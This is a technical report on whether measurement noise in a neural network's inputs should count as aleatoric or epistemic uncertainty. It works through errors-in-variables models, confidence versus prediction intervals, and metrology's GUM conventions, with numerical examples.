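# Input noise as aleatoric uncertainty in neural network predictions, compared with the classical statistical view

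## Noise in the input, noise in the label, and the question of what to call them

Regression predicts a numerical quantity from other quantities, such as a star's temperature from its spectrum or the air pollution at one street corner from sensors at others. A neural network used for regression is a function f with many adjustable numbers, called parameters and usually written θ. Training adjusts the parameters until the function's outputs come close to a set of recorded answers. Even small networks have many parameters; Ting (2025) used more than 4,000 to fit a straight line in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II*.

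Both the labels and the inputs in a dataset can contain error. The *label* (y), or recorded answer, may be inaccurate because whatever produced it was imprecise. The input may also be inaccurate. For example, a patient's blood pressure varies from one cuff reading to the next, and a faint star gives a noisy spectrum. The *true input* (ζ, the Greek letter zeta) is the error-free value, which normally nobody sees, and the *observed input* (x) is the measured value that the network receives. Similarly, the label scatters around an *underlying value*, f(ζ).

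Statisticians measure such scatter by the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, or by the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. *Input noise* (σ_x) is the standard deviation of the error in the observed input, and *output noise* (σ_y), often called label noise, is the standard deviation of the error in the label.

Deep-learning researchers have mostly focused on noise in the label. Ting attributes this to the development of neural networks in computer vision and language processing, where input noise is negligible. The standard architectures therefore have few ways to handle it. Astronomers adopted these architectures even though their signals are often only about ten times larger than the noise.

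### Two models of the same data

The usual regression model in deep learning has one source of noise:

y = f(x) + ε_y

Here ε_y is a random error with mean zero and standard deviation σ_y. Anyone who uses this equation takes the reading for the true input and plugs it straight into the function. *DnNP* (2026), a paper on networks for noisy sensor data, accordingly speaks of a *plug-in model*. The alternative has two equations:

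x = ζ + ε_x

y = f(ζ) + ε_y

This is the *errors-in-variables model*. The function now acts on ζ, and the reading x is a noisy measurement of ζ, much as the label is a noisy measurement of f(ζ). If σ_x shrinks to zero, the two models coincide.

When σ_x is not zero, they differ in which error terms account for the scatter. On a plot of labels against readings, input noise shifts each point horizontally. The plug-in model can account for this shift only through ε_y, so its fitted output noise is too large and mixes the two errors. The input's share cannot be recovered from that one number.

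### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Researchers divide the uncertainty of predictions into two kinds. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness in the data (*alea* is Latin for a die), and *epistemic* uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), a survey by Eyke Hüllermeier and Willem Waegeman, repeats an example about a weather forecaster. She may be quite certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or she may estimate it at 20% from very little data. The 50% chance is roughly aleatoric uncertainty, and the doubt about the 20% estimate is epistemic.

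The survey adds the practical criterion that the epistemic part is reducible and the aleatoric part is not. Alex Kendall and Yarin Gal had already tied this criterion to data in 2017, defining epistemic uncertainty as the kind that "can be explained away given enough data". Young (2026) disputes their definition in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, which calls it the most-cited in the field.

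The terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are older than machine learning. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, trace them to two ideas of probability, one as the stable frequency of an event and the other as a degree of belief. When engineers and risk analysts adopted the terms, they counted expert judgement, extra variables and the right choice of model as "knowledge". Deep networks are so flexible that researchers later tended to assume they could represent the true relationship, which left only the parameter values unknown. Vocabulary also played a part, because "the model" in machine learning usually means the trained network, whereas a physicist is more likely to mean an account of how the data came about, as the review *Machine Learning* (2025) points out.

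Bayesian statistics expresses such ignorance as a probability distribution over the unknown quantity. The *prior* distribution describes what is known before seeing the data, and the *posterior* distribution describes what is known afterwards. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior is proportional to the prior multiplied by the probability of the data for each possible value of the unknown. For a network, the posterior p(θ | D) describes the uncertainty about the parameters θ that remains given the training data D. It normally narrows as D grows, which is why parameter uncertainty counts as epistemic. The *standard deep-learning split* treats output noise as aleatoric and parameter uncertainty as epistemic, and assumes the input is exact.

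### Martin and Elster's claim

In *Errors-in-Variables for deep learning*, Martin and Elster (2021) argue that users in many regression problems want f(ζ), the function's value at the true input ζ, rather than another noisy label, so output noise does not belong in the uncertainty of the prediction. With enough training data, parameter uncertainty can become as small as one likes, but uncertainty about ζ remains because the user has only the noisy input x. Martin and Elster call this remaining uncertainty aleatoric, and argue that this usage agrees better with statistics.

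Neural networks had been trained with errors-in-variables models before. *Aleatoric uncertainty for Errors-in-Variables models in deep regression*, a revised version of Martin and Elster (2021), cites examples from the late 1990s, along with early Bayesian work on uncertain inputs that required computations too heavy for most modern networks. Martin and Elster added a Bayesian method that scales to larger networks and the argument about the word "aleatoric". Usage elsewhere is unsettled. *DeepUQ* (2024) treats noise in both x and y as aleatoric, while *Unified Uncertainties* (2024) lists input uncertainty as a separate type.

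This matters in practice when someone has to report the uncertainty of a prediction. Suppose a laboratory has trained a plug-in network on so much data that the parameters are effectively known, and it wants the underlying value for a new reading. The standard split does not give it a suitable uncertainty for that value. The epistemic part alone is close to zero and ignores the sensor's error. Adding the fitted output noise includes the sensor's error but mixes it with error in the labels, which the laboratory does not care about.

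The omission looks odd to a measurement scientist, who would normally start with the inputs. Metrology has a common guide, the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM), so that laboratories evaluate and report uncertainties in a comparable way. *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology* (2024) explains the simplest case, in which the formula linking the inputs to the result is known and each input has a stated probability distribution. Together these determine the distribution of the result, which then has to be calculated accurately enough. A neural network doesn't meet the first condition, because its formula has to be learned from data and is itself uncertain. Machine-learning researchers have understandably concentrated on this new problem, but the uncertainty in the inputs still has to be accounted for. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann,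 Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) calls a physics result with no uncertainty attached scientifically incomplete.

The name given to the uncertainty matters less than its estimated value, but it can affect what people do about it. A reader who sees a large epistemic term will be inclined to collect more training data. If the problem is a poor sensor, that money is wasted and should have gone toward a better one. But Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede in their survey that an agent that must decide immediately may not care which source its uncertainty came from. Such an agent mainly needs the total to include the right terms.

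### Three uses of "classical"

The word "classical" has three meanings in this literature, and Martin and Elster use two of them in the same paper. When they write that input uncertainty often fits the "classical statistical view", they mean the older discipline of statistics, where errors-in-variables models have existed for decades. This report calls that *classical statistics*. They also put "classical" in quotation marks to describe the treatment they criticise, which takes output noise as the aleatoric part of the uncertainty and parameter uncertainty as the epistemic part. That convention is a fairly recent one from deep learning, and this report calls it the *standard deep-learning split*.

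*Classical error* means that the reading scatters around the true value, as repeated blood-pressure readings do. In *Berkson error*, the true value scatters around the reading. For example, a biologist schedules a sample for the tenth minute and writes down "10", but actually takes it a little before or after. Sherlock, Boon and colleagues (2026) define the two terms this way in *Does Timing Matter?* and warn that some authors use "classical error" differently, for an error that is independent of the true value and averages zero. Below, "classical error" refers to the direction of the scatter.

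Martin and Elster sometimes call f(ζ) the "true label". Here, "label" always means the recorded output, including its noise, and "underlying value" means f(ζ).

### A numerical example

One invented example shows most of the effects in this subject. The true input ζ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the function is f(ζ) = 2ζ, the same line that Ting uses. The input and output errors are both normal with mean 0 and variance 0.25, so σ_x and σ_y are both 0.5. The errors are independent of each other and of ζ, and the input error is a classical error.

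A single draw from this set-up might look as follows.

| Quantity | Symbol | Value | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| True input | ζ | 1.2 | nobody |
| Observed input | x = ζ + ε_x | 1.0 | everybody |
| Underlying value | f(ζ) = 2ζ | 2.4 | nobody |
| Label | y = 2ζ + ε_y | 2.7 | only those with the training data |

The input error in this example is half as large as the spread of the true inputs. This gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 2, whereas the astronomers' figure is closer to 10. A smaller error would produce the same effects, but they would be harder to see.

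Now somebody hands over a new reading x, with no label. What can one infer about the true input? By Bayes' theorem, the posterior of ζ is proportional to the probability of the reading given ζ, multiplied by the prior for ζ:

p(ζ | x) ∝ exp(−(x − ζ)² / (2 × 0.25)) × exp(−ζ² / 2)

The two exponents add up to −½ [4(x − ζ)² + ζ²]. Multiplying out the bracket and completing the square gives

4(x − ζ)² + ζ² = 5ζ² − 8xζ + 4x² = 5(ζ − 0.8x)² + 0.8x²

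The last term does not contain ζ, so it only affects the constant of proportionality. The rest is the exponent of a normal distribution with mean 0.8x and variance 0.2, which is the distribution of the true input given a reading x.

The factor of 0.8 comes from knowing the population being measured, and it applies even though the instrument is unbiased. True inputs near zero are more common than extreme ones, so a high reading is more often a moderate value pushed up than a very high value pushed down. For a reading of 2, a true input of 2 would need no error, while a true input of 1.6 would need an error of 0.4. But 1.6 is so much more common in the population that, given the reading, it is about one and a half times as probable as 2.

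The posterior variance is below both 1, the variance of ζ before the reading, and 0.25, the variance of the instrument's error, because the prior and the reading each contribute information. When the prior and the error are both normal, the reciprocals of their variances add. The prior contributes 1/1 and the reading 1/0.25, which sum to 5, so the posterior variance is 1/5.

Martin and Elster give the general formula for a true input with mean 0 and variance λ². The posterior mean is x / (1 + σ_x²/λ²), and the posterior variance is σ_x² / (1 + σ_x²/λ²). With λ² = 1 and σ_x² = 0.25, both denominators are 1.25, so the posterior mean is 0.8x and the posterior variance is 0.2. *DnNP* gives the version for several inputs, where the prior can also have a nonzero mean.

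In their own experiments Martin and Elster let λ grow without limit, which gives a *flat* prior, under which every true input is equally plausible before the reading. The posterior then has mean x and variance σ_x², so a reading of 2 gives a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.25, instead of 1.6 and 0.2. This does little harm for their simulated data, because in the revised paper they drew the true inputs evenly from a fixed range, and a flat prior is almost exactly right away from the ends of such a range. It would be a mistake in the bell-shaped example here. A flat prior may be the best available when nobody knows how the true inputs are spread, but it is still an assumption about the population, and anyone who uses it should say so.

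For the reading of 1.0 in the table, the posterior has mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.45. A normal distribution has 95% of its probability within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean, which here is the range from −0.08 to 1.68. Doubling both ends gives a range of about −0.15 to 3.35 for the underlying value. This interval is wide even though the function is known exactly and label noise is not yet included.

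## Deciding whether the prediction is of the label or of the value behind it

The range from −0.15 to 3.35 is for the underlying value at a reading of 1.0. A range for the label at that reading would have to be wider, because the label has an error of its own. First courses on regression usually teach this difference with exact inputs, where it is easiest to see, so suppose that the sensor in the numerical example is perfect (σ_x = 0) and everything else stays the same.

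### Confidence intervals and prediction intervals

A *confidence interval* for the regression function is a range for f at a chosen input. A *prediction interval* is a range for a new observation at that input, noise included. Gruber and colleagues give the prediction interval for a linear model with normal noise:

x₀′β̂ ± t σ̂ √(1 + x₀′(X′X)⁻¹x₀)

Here x₀ is the new input, a vector with a 1 in front for the intercept, and β̂ holds the fitted coefficients, so x₀′β̂ is the height of the fitted line at x₀. X is the table of training inputs and σ̂ is the estimated output noise. The multiplier t depends on the number of data points minus the number of coefficients, and for a 95% interval it approaches 1.96 as the number of data points grows. The confidence interval is the same expression without the 1 under the square root.

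The 1 under the root represents the noise in the new observation, and the other term represents the error in the fitted line. For a straight line through n points, that other term equals

1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

where x̄ is the average training input. Both parts shrink roughly in proportion to 1/n. The second is larger the further x₀ lies from the middle of the data, which is why extrapolation is risky. More data does nothing to the 1.

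The table below shows the two intervals for the running example at an input of 1, assuming the training inputs have mean 0 and variance 1 and the estimate σ̂ is exactly 0.5.

| Training points | 95% confidence interval for the function | 95% prediction interval for a new label |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±0.33 | ±1.10 |
| 200 | ±0.10 | ±0.99 |
| 20,000 | ±0.01 | ±0.98 |
| unlimited | 0 | ±0.98 |

Confusing the confidence interval with the prediction interval is a large mistake in either direction. With 20,000 points, the confidence interval would contain fewer than 2% of new labels. The prediction interval would practically always contain the underlying value, but it would be about a hundred times wider than necessary.

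The variances under the square root in the prediction interval add, but the widths do not. With 20 points, the fitted line alone gives ±0.33 and the noise alone gives ±1.05, yet the prediction interval is ±1.10. Gruber and colleagues remark that even in this simple model the total uncertainty does not split into a sum of an aleatoric part and an estimation part, which is true of the widths. Their version of the bias-variance decomposition uses squared units, so its terms do add. The expected squared error of a prediction is the variance of the label at that input, plus the variance of the fitted prediction across training sets, plus the squared bias. The bias is the difference between the average fitted prediction and the true mean. Neither interval includes it, because both formulas assume the truth is a straight line.

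The formulas don't carry over directly to neural networks, which often have more parameters than there are data points. People who use networks usually estimate how much of the uncertainty comes from the fitted function by using a Bayesian posterior or several separately trained networks. They still have to decide whether they are predicting the label or the value behind it.

### What "95%" refers to

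In the frequentist view, the value f(x₀) is fixed and the interval varies with the training data. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture f(x₀) in 95% of repetitions, each with a new training set. A 95% prediction interval comes from a procedure that would capture a new label at x₀ in 95% of repetitions, where both the training set and the label are drawn again each time. In both cases, the 95% describes the procedure and does not give the probability that a particular calculated interval contains its target.

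A Bayesian 95% *credible interval* does contain the unknown quantity with probability 95%, given the data and the prior. The corresponding interval for a new label comes from the *posterior predictive distribution*, which averages the model's predictions over the posterior of the parameters and includes the output noise. For a linear model with a suitably vague prior, the frequentist and Bayesian intervals are numerically the same, so mixing up their interpretations often has no visible effect.

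With an informative prior they differ, as the running example shows once the noisy sensor is back. The interval given by the reading ±0.98 contains the true input in 95% of repeated readings, whatever that input is. The posterior from the numerical example gives a narrower interval, 0.8x ± 0.88, which contains the true input for 95% of the items in the population. For an item whose true input is 0, however, it does so in about 97% of readings, and for one whose true input is 3, in only about 75%. Items like the second are rare, so they barely affect the average, but the lower rate matters to an engineer responsible for one of them. Doubling all the endpoints gives the corresponding intervals for f(ζ), with the same percentages.

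The choice between a frequentist and a Bayesian interpretation is separate from the choice of what to predict. Both a frequentist and a Bayesian can give an interval for the function's value or for a new label. Switching to a Bayesian network therefore doesn't settle whether the interval should include output noise.

### How measurement scientists state uncertainty

Metrologists first decide what the target is. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) maintains the GUM, which is now a suite of documents introduced by JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023). The core text is still JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), a lightly corrected edition of the 1995 guide. The newest part, ISO's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2026), is a volume of examples published in July.

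An evaluation under the GUM starts from the *measurand*, the quantity someone intends to measure. In its 2023 introduction, the JCGM describes measurement uncertainty as the doubt that remains about the measurand's true value after the measurement. The 2008 text defines it more mathematically as a parameter, such as a standard deviation, that characterises "the dispersion of the values that could reasonably be attributed to the measurand".

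Metrologists still disagree about which wording to prefer. According to the minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), about 450 people at a webinar in July 2025 gave their opinion on a proposal to put the "doubt" definition into the international vocabulary of metrology. Two-thirds were in favour, but half also wanted more justification, and the draft that the committee agreed to put to a vote in January 2026 keeps the older definition. Under both definitions, the uncertainty is about the value of the measurand, not the next reading.

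The simplest case is a set of repeated readings. Suppose a laboratory takes 25 readings from an instrument, and they have a standard deviation of 0.5. If there are no other sources of uncertainty, the laboratory reports the average as its estimate of the quantity being measured, with a standard uncertainty of 0.5/√25, or 0.1. A twenty-sixth reading would still scatter by 0.5, but the laboratory is not trying to predict that reading. With a single reading, the two numbers would be equal, which may be one reason people confuse them.

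The JCGM's 2008 text also works through a regression. A laboratory calibrates a thermometer by comparing 11 of its readings, between about 21 °C and 27 °C, with known reference temperatures. It then fits a straight line to the corrections to the readings. The observed corrections scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 0.0035 °C, but the correction predicted by the line has a standard uncertainty of only 0.0011 °C in the middle of the range. That uncertainty rises to 0.0041 °C at 30 °C, which is outside the range.

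These figures correspond to a confidence interval, because the calculation includes the uncertainty of the intercept and slope but not the scatter around the line. To predict the next *observed* correction, the laboratory would have had to add that scatter, which would have raised the two uncertainties to about 0.0037 °C and 0.0054 °C.

This example assumes that the thermometer readings are exact, as in the plug-in model, but the JCGM states the assumption openly and elsewhere advises including every source that contributes meaningfully to the uncertainty. A laboratory with a noisy thermometer would have to add the uncertainty of the reading before stating a temperature.

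The GUM's two categories of evaluation are easy to mistake for aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. A *Type A* evaluation uses statistical analysis of repeated observations, while a *Type B* evaluation uses other information, such as a calibration certificate or experience. The JCGM's 2008 text states that the labels describe how someone evaluated a component of uncertainty and imply no difference in its nature. One reason it gives for avoiding the older labels "random" and "systematic" is that a random component of one measurement can become a systematic component of the next, when someone uses the first result as an input. It accepts probability as frequency for Type A and as degree of belief for Type B, then combines the resulting variances in the same way.

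Martin and Elster belonged to this tradition. Both worked at the Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt, Germany's national metrology institute, and Elster was a member of the JCGM's working group on the GUM.

### The standard deep-learning split

Most deep-learning researchers make the other choice and predict the label. Kendall and Gal's 2017 paper gave the standard split the form in which many people learned it, with applications to estimating depth in images and to dividing images into labelled regions. In the regression version, the network has two outputs for each input, a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The second output is often called a *variance head*. For each training example, training tries to reduce

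(y − μ(x))² / (2σ²(x)) + ½ log σ²(x)

The first term penalises errors, but less so where the network predicts a large variance. The logarithm stops the network from predicting a large variance everywhere. As Gruber and colleagues note, examples with high predicted uncertainty influence training less, which makes the model more robust to noisy data.

The network can learn the label noise without being given its size, because if the mean is correct, the expression is smallest on average when σ²(x) equals the variance of the labels among examples with the same x. In the running example with a perfect sensor, a well-trained variance head would output 0.25, the true output variance. It would output 1.05 with the noisy sensor, because the sensor's error adds to the variance.

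The epistemic part comes from using several plausible sets of parameters. These may be draws from an approximate posterior, or the members of an *ensemble*, a group of networks trained separately on the same task. The predictive variance is then

average of the σ²(x) values + variance of the μ(x) values

Suppose three networks predict means of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, and variances of 0.24, 0.25 and 0.26. The aleatoric part is 0.25 and the epistemic part is about 0.007. Their total, about 0.257, is the variance of a new *label*, so the standard split amounts to a Bayesian prediction interval divided into two parts.

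For classification, researchers usually replace variance with *entropy*, which measures how spread out a set of class probabilities is. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when every class is equally likely. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the probabilities averaged across the networks. The aleatoric part is the average of the individual networks' entropies, and the epistemic part is the total minus the aleatoric part.

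For example, suppose every network in an ensemble gives two classes a probability of 50% each. The total uncertainty is one bit, the average entropy of the networks' predictions is also one bit, and the epistemic part is zero. Now suppose half the networks give the first class a probability of 100% and the other half give the second class 100%. The averaged probabilities are again 50% each, so the total is still one bit, but each network's prediction has zero entropy, so all of the uncertainty is epistemic. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, compare the first case to doctors who all say they are too unsure to make a diagnosis, and the second to doctors who make contradictory diagnoses.

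Researchers still commonly split predictive uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric parts. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (Klein, 2025) introduces Bayesian networks as producing predictions whose variance decomposes into these two parts. Heiss and colleagues explicitly equate aleatoric uncertainty with label noise. Their method adjusts an existing ensemble with two constants, one for the uncertainty in each network's predictions and one for the disagreement between networks. They choose the constants that make the labels in a held-out dataset most probable. On text-classification tasks, this lowered the error measure, the negative log-likelihood, by up to 15% compared with earlier calibration methods. The method is a sensible way to tune predictions of labels, but it can't directly check predictions of a value behind the labels, because it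 compares predictions only with the labels themselves.

Researchers sometimes describe aleatoric uncertainty as coming from the input and then measure it at the output. Luo, Gooya and Ho (2025), in *UDF-GMA*, built a network to detect signs of neurological problems in preterm infants from video. A pose-estimation program first estimates the position of the infant's joints in each frame. The network uses only the resulting sequence of poses to classify the movements as normal or as "poor repertoire", a monotonous pattern. The estimated poses are noisy, partly because infants' bodies block the view of their limbs and partly because pose-estimation programs trained on adults are less accurate on infants.

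Luo and colleagues say that aleatoric uncertainty arises from the input data, typically from noise in the pose estimates. They formally define it as the spread of the output given the input and the parameters. A separate head in the network computes it from an internal representation of the poses, and the poses enter that calculation as exact numbers. Luo and colleagues note that they have no direct supervision for this quantity, so the head must learn from the classification labels.

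This head may well respond to noisy poses, since it can learn to output a higher uncertainty for jittery sequences if they tend to be misclassified. But it can learn the same from borderline movements, or from mistakes by the experts who supplied the labels. Although the output is described as input noise, it is the spread of the labels from every cause, so a hospital could not tell from this number alone whether better pose estimation would help.

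### Does output noise belong in the answer?

Martin and Elster begin their objection with a limited case, in which the goal is the value of the regression function at a known input. The output noise σ_y is then not part of the uncertainty about that value, just as the 1 under the root in a prediction interval does not appear in a confidence interval. To support the claim that the parameter uncertainty shrinks, they cite the Bernstein-von Mises theorem, which states that under certain conditions a posterior narrows around the true parameters as the data grow. Neural networks don't strictly satisfy the usual conditions, because different parameter values can produce the same function, but the argument only needs the function's value to converge.

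Yet in practice, predictions stay uncertain however much training data there is. The standard split accounts for this with σ_y. Martin and Elster object that this uses output noise to represent what is really uncertainty about ζ. Their objection does not depend on whether that uncertainty should be called "aleatoric".

The objection is strongest when the network predicts a calibrated physical quantity. Suppose a company sells a gas sensor in which a network converts raw signals into a concentration. The company trained the network on labels from a reference instrument whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, and it had enough data to learn the function almost perfectly. A customer wants to know the concentration in the air, not what the reference instrument would have shown. If the company had used a better reference instrument, the network would have learned the same function and the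 customer's reading would be just as trustworthy, but the "aleatoric uncertainty" in the standard split would have been lower. That quantity therefore cannot be the customer's uncertainty about the gas.

The case is this simple only if all of the output noise is error in recording the label. Suppose the sensor's signal also depends on humidity, which nobody measured. Two samples with the same true signal can then have different concentrations, and f(ζ) is only the average concentration at that signal. The output noise then includes the difference between that average and the actual concentration, and the customer cares about that difference. Gruber and colleagues give the general formula for an omitted variable. The variance of the label at a given input is the average variance that would remain if the variable were known, plus the average squared shift caused by leaving it out.

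This makes a third possible target, the actual value for the item in front of the user. Suppose that of the output variance of 0.25 in the running example, 0.16 is recording error and 0.09 is real variation between items with the same true input. With a perfect sensor and unlimited data, the 95% intervals are:

| Target | Variance that counts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Function value f(ζ) | 0 | 0 |
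| Actual value for this item | 0.09 | ±0.59 |
| Next recorded label | 0.25 | ±0.98 |

When the first two rows differ, a laboratory that wants the actual value and drops σ_y entirely will understate its uncertainty. In the GUM, the JCGM tells users to add input quantities if the data show that a measurement model is not adequate for the accuracy required. If necessary, these include a quantity for incomplete knowledge of some effect. In the gas example, the company could either measure humidity or keep a term of 0.09 for not knowing it.

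The fitted σ_y does not show how to divide the 0.25. One way to find out is to label some items twice. An item's real value does not change between the two labels, so in this example half the average squared difference between the labels would be about 0.16. This test would miss errors that repeat, such as those from a reference instrument that always reads high for a certain kind of sample.

Nearly all of the output noise in a house's sale price is real variation in price, because a land registry records the price with almost no error. The scatter around the regression function comes from whatever the inputs leave out, such as the view, the state of the roof and how badly the seller needed to move. A family selling its house will receive one actual price, which may differ from the average for similar houses, so it needs the prediction interval. Martin and Elster's objection does not apply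 here, because they restrict it to regression problems where the goal is the function. Heiss and colleagues use a related example, whether a house sells within a month given only its price and floor area, to show that adding an informative input such as location can reduce this kind of uncertainty.

Even for house prices, the target depends on who uses the prediction. A lender with 10,000 mortgaged houses may care mainly about their average value. If the scatter is independent from house to house, output noise that gives ±0.98 for one house gives only about ±0.01 for the average. But an error in the fitted function can push thousands of valuations in the same direction, so it may not average out. The lender therefore has much more reason than the family to worry about errors in the function, even if both use the same network and data.

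## Deciding whether input noise is aleatoric

Suppose the sensor in the running example is noisy again, but the function is known exactly from unlimited training data. After one reading, the true input ζ has a variance of 0.2, so the underlying value, f(ζ) = 2ζ, has a variance of 4 × 0.2 = 0.8. This is the only uncertainty for a user who wants f(ζ). People agree on the arithmetic but disagree about whether to call the 0.8 aleatoric or epistemic.

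Engineers disagree about this too. *Uncertainty Annotations for Holistic Test Description of Cyber-physical Energy Systems* (2025) lists random measurement errors in hardware experiments and fluctuations in sunlight as examples of aleatory uncertainty (engineers' usual spelling of "aleatoric"). Mahadevan's lecture slides, *Uncertainty Aggregation* (2018), list measurement errors in a model's inputs as epistemic. Neither classification is a mistake, because several definitions of the two terms are in common use, and they classify input noise differently.

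### More training data

Martin and Elster define aleatoric uncertainty as whatever remains "even with an infinite training set". The 0.80 does remain. Training pairs can at best reveal the function, the spread of the true inputs and the usual size of the errors. They contain no information about the error in a particular new reading, because that error arose separately. Someone who had seen infinitely many pairs would know that labels at a reading of 1.0 average 1.6 and have a variance of 1.05, but still couldn't tell whether the item that just produced this reading has a true input of 0.4 or 1.2.

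This holds only for errors that vary randomly from one reading to the next. Suppose the sensor also reads 0.3 too high every time, and nobody has noticed. All the training readings contain the same shift, so the network learns which labels go with shifted readings, and its predictions for new readings from that sensor are right on average. Unlimited training data removes the effect of a constant offset but not the effect of random scatter. If the new reading comes from a different sensor with a different offset, the training data no longer corrects for it.

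Using this definition, a laboratory would correctly conclude that labeling more examples won't fix a problem with the sensor. Most deep-learning researchers already use the definition, so Martin and Elster can fairly expect them to accept that input noise is aleatoric.

The weak point is inferring that uncertainty is aleatoric because training data doesn't remove it. Young constructed a case in which this inference fails. Every training example has the input 0, and a fair coin decides its label. At the input 1, the label always equals a fixed hidden bit, and the task is to predict that label. The training examples contain no information about the hidden bit, so the uncertainty stays at one bit however many there are, but a single labelled example at the input 1 removes it.

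The usual entropy measure counts all of this uncertainty as epistemic, because someone who knew the hidden bit would have no doubt left. But epistemic uncertainty is usually defined as the part that more training data removes, which excludes this uncertainty. Young proves from this that no classification can satisfy both the measure and the definition. The proposed remedy is to specify which data would remove the uncertainty. More of the same data would remove *sample-reducible* uncertainty, while only data from a different source would remove *mechanism-reducible* uncertainty. Both count as epistemic, and aleatoric uncertainty is what would remain for someone who knew the hidden quantity.

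In the running example, ζ corresponds to the hidden bit. Pairs from other items carry no information about this item's true input, but another reading of the same item does. Under Young's scheme, the 0.80 is therefore mechanism-reducible epistemic uncertainty. This is the opposite of Martin and Elster's classification, although both rest on the same fact about training data. The entropy measure gives the same result as Young's scheme if ζ is among the unknowns, because learning ζ would lower the entropy of the label by ½ log₂(1.05/0.25), or about one bit. If the unknowns include only the network's parameters, as they normally do, the epistemic part is zero and all the uncertainty about the label counts as aleatoric.

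### More readings of the same input

Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe epistemic uncertainty as reducible by any additional information, not only training data. They compare a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". A person may be equally unsure about the coin and the word, but can look up the word in a dictionary.

Additional information about ζ is often cheap, since someone can simply take another reading. Averaging n readings with independent errors divides the error variance by n. The reciprocals of the variances still add, so the true input has a variance of 1/(1 + 4n), and the underlying value has a variance of

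4 / (1 + 4n)

The variance of f(ζ) is 0.80 with one reading, 0.24 with four and 0.06 with sixteen, and the 95% interval narrows from ±1.75 to ±0.95 to ±0.49. The extra readings change only what the laboratory knows about ζ, while the function and the training data stay the same, so by the wider criterion the uncertainty looks epistemic.

Haußmann and colleagues draw a distinction for physicists that supports this reading. Individual radioactive decays are random by physical law and can't be predicted, but the error bar on the average decay rate shrinks as the counts accumulate. They classify that error bar as epistemic because it describes an estimate of a fixed quantity, not the randomness of a single event. Similarly, photons from a faint star arrive at random, yet a longer exposure measures the star's brightness better. Even if the error in each reading of ζ is completely random, the uncertainty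 about ζ is still about a fixed quantity. This is probably the best argument for calling the 0.80 epistemic.

An obvious objection is that the same argument would reclassify output noise. Label noise is the standard example of aleatoric uncertainty, but a laboratory could label an item sixteen times with its reference instrument and average the results, which would reduce the error variance from 0.25 to about 0.016. If uncertainty is epistemic whenever the measurement can be repeated, then recording errors in labels are epistemic too, and very little uncertainty in a laboratory is aleatoric.

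The reply works only for labels that somebody has already recorded. The error in a future label has not happened yet, so we can't learn it from earlier labels, however many we have, and the 0.25 stays. The error in the reading x has already happened and is only unknown, so more readings can reduce the 0.80. This difference matters to a user who wants to predict a label. For a user who wants f(ζ), the error in a future label is irrelevant, and the two kinds of measurement error behave alike. One extra label of the item would reduce the 0.80 to 0.19, about as much as a few extra readings would.

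Heiss and colleagues argue that collecting more examples reduces epistemic uncertainty, while measuring more features of each example reduces aleatoric uncertainty. They suggest that these effects could serve as definitions. By this account, a second reading of the same item is an additional feature, so the uncertainty that falls from 0.80 to 0.06 is aleatoric, as Martin and Elster label it. But it is not "irreducible", a word people still attach to aleatoric uncertainty by habit. Heiss and colleagues add that lowering the noise also reduces epistemic uncertainty indirectly, because a network learns faster from cleaner data.

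Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, choose the opposite label, epistemic, in a comparable situation. One problem they consider is the ambiguous question put to a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots. The user knows what the question means, but its wording leaves the meaning open, so the input is an imperfect record of something definite. They define epistemic uncertainty as the part that an experiment could reduce, and they count asking the user to clarify as an experiment. They criticise Hou and colleagues (2024) for calling this uncertainty aleatoric on the grounds that it comes from the data, and then proposing to reduce it by asking the user.

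The criticism is fair if "aleatoric" means "irreducible", but not if it means only that more training data won't help. Martin and Elster use the word in the second sense, so they aren't wrong just because repeated readings can reduce the uncertainty. But a reader who sees "aleatoric" undefined in a report may well conclude that nothing can be done about the uncertainty, even when three more readings could have halved the width of the interval.

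### What the modeller can do about it

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues conclude that the line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the available apparatus. Engineers had reached a similar view much earlier. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory if the modeller sees none.

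A nurse can reduce the uncertainty about a patient's true blood pressure by measuring it again, so the uncertainty is epistemic. For a researcher who has only one reading from a ten-year-old file, it is aleatoric, even though the variance may be identical. This distinction is useful for planning work because it sorts uncertainties by whether anyone can act on them. But it is an awkward description of the uncertainty itself, because the same reading changes category if the cuff breaks or the patient goes home.

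It also leaves open what counts as reducing uncertainty. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) treats the random errors of a detection sensor as aleatory, but says the main way to lessen their effects is to switch to a more reliable or an independent detector. One could object that a planner who foresees a better detector sees a way to reduce the uncertainty, which would make it epistemic. The report's usage makes sense only if the existing sensor is part of the model, so that replacing it means starting a new model. The advice to switch detectors is sound whether the uncertainty is called aleatory or epistemic, and it concerns the choice of sensor more than the collection of samples.

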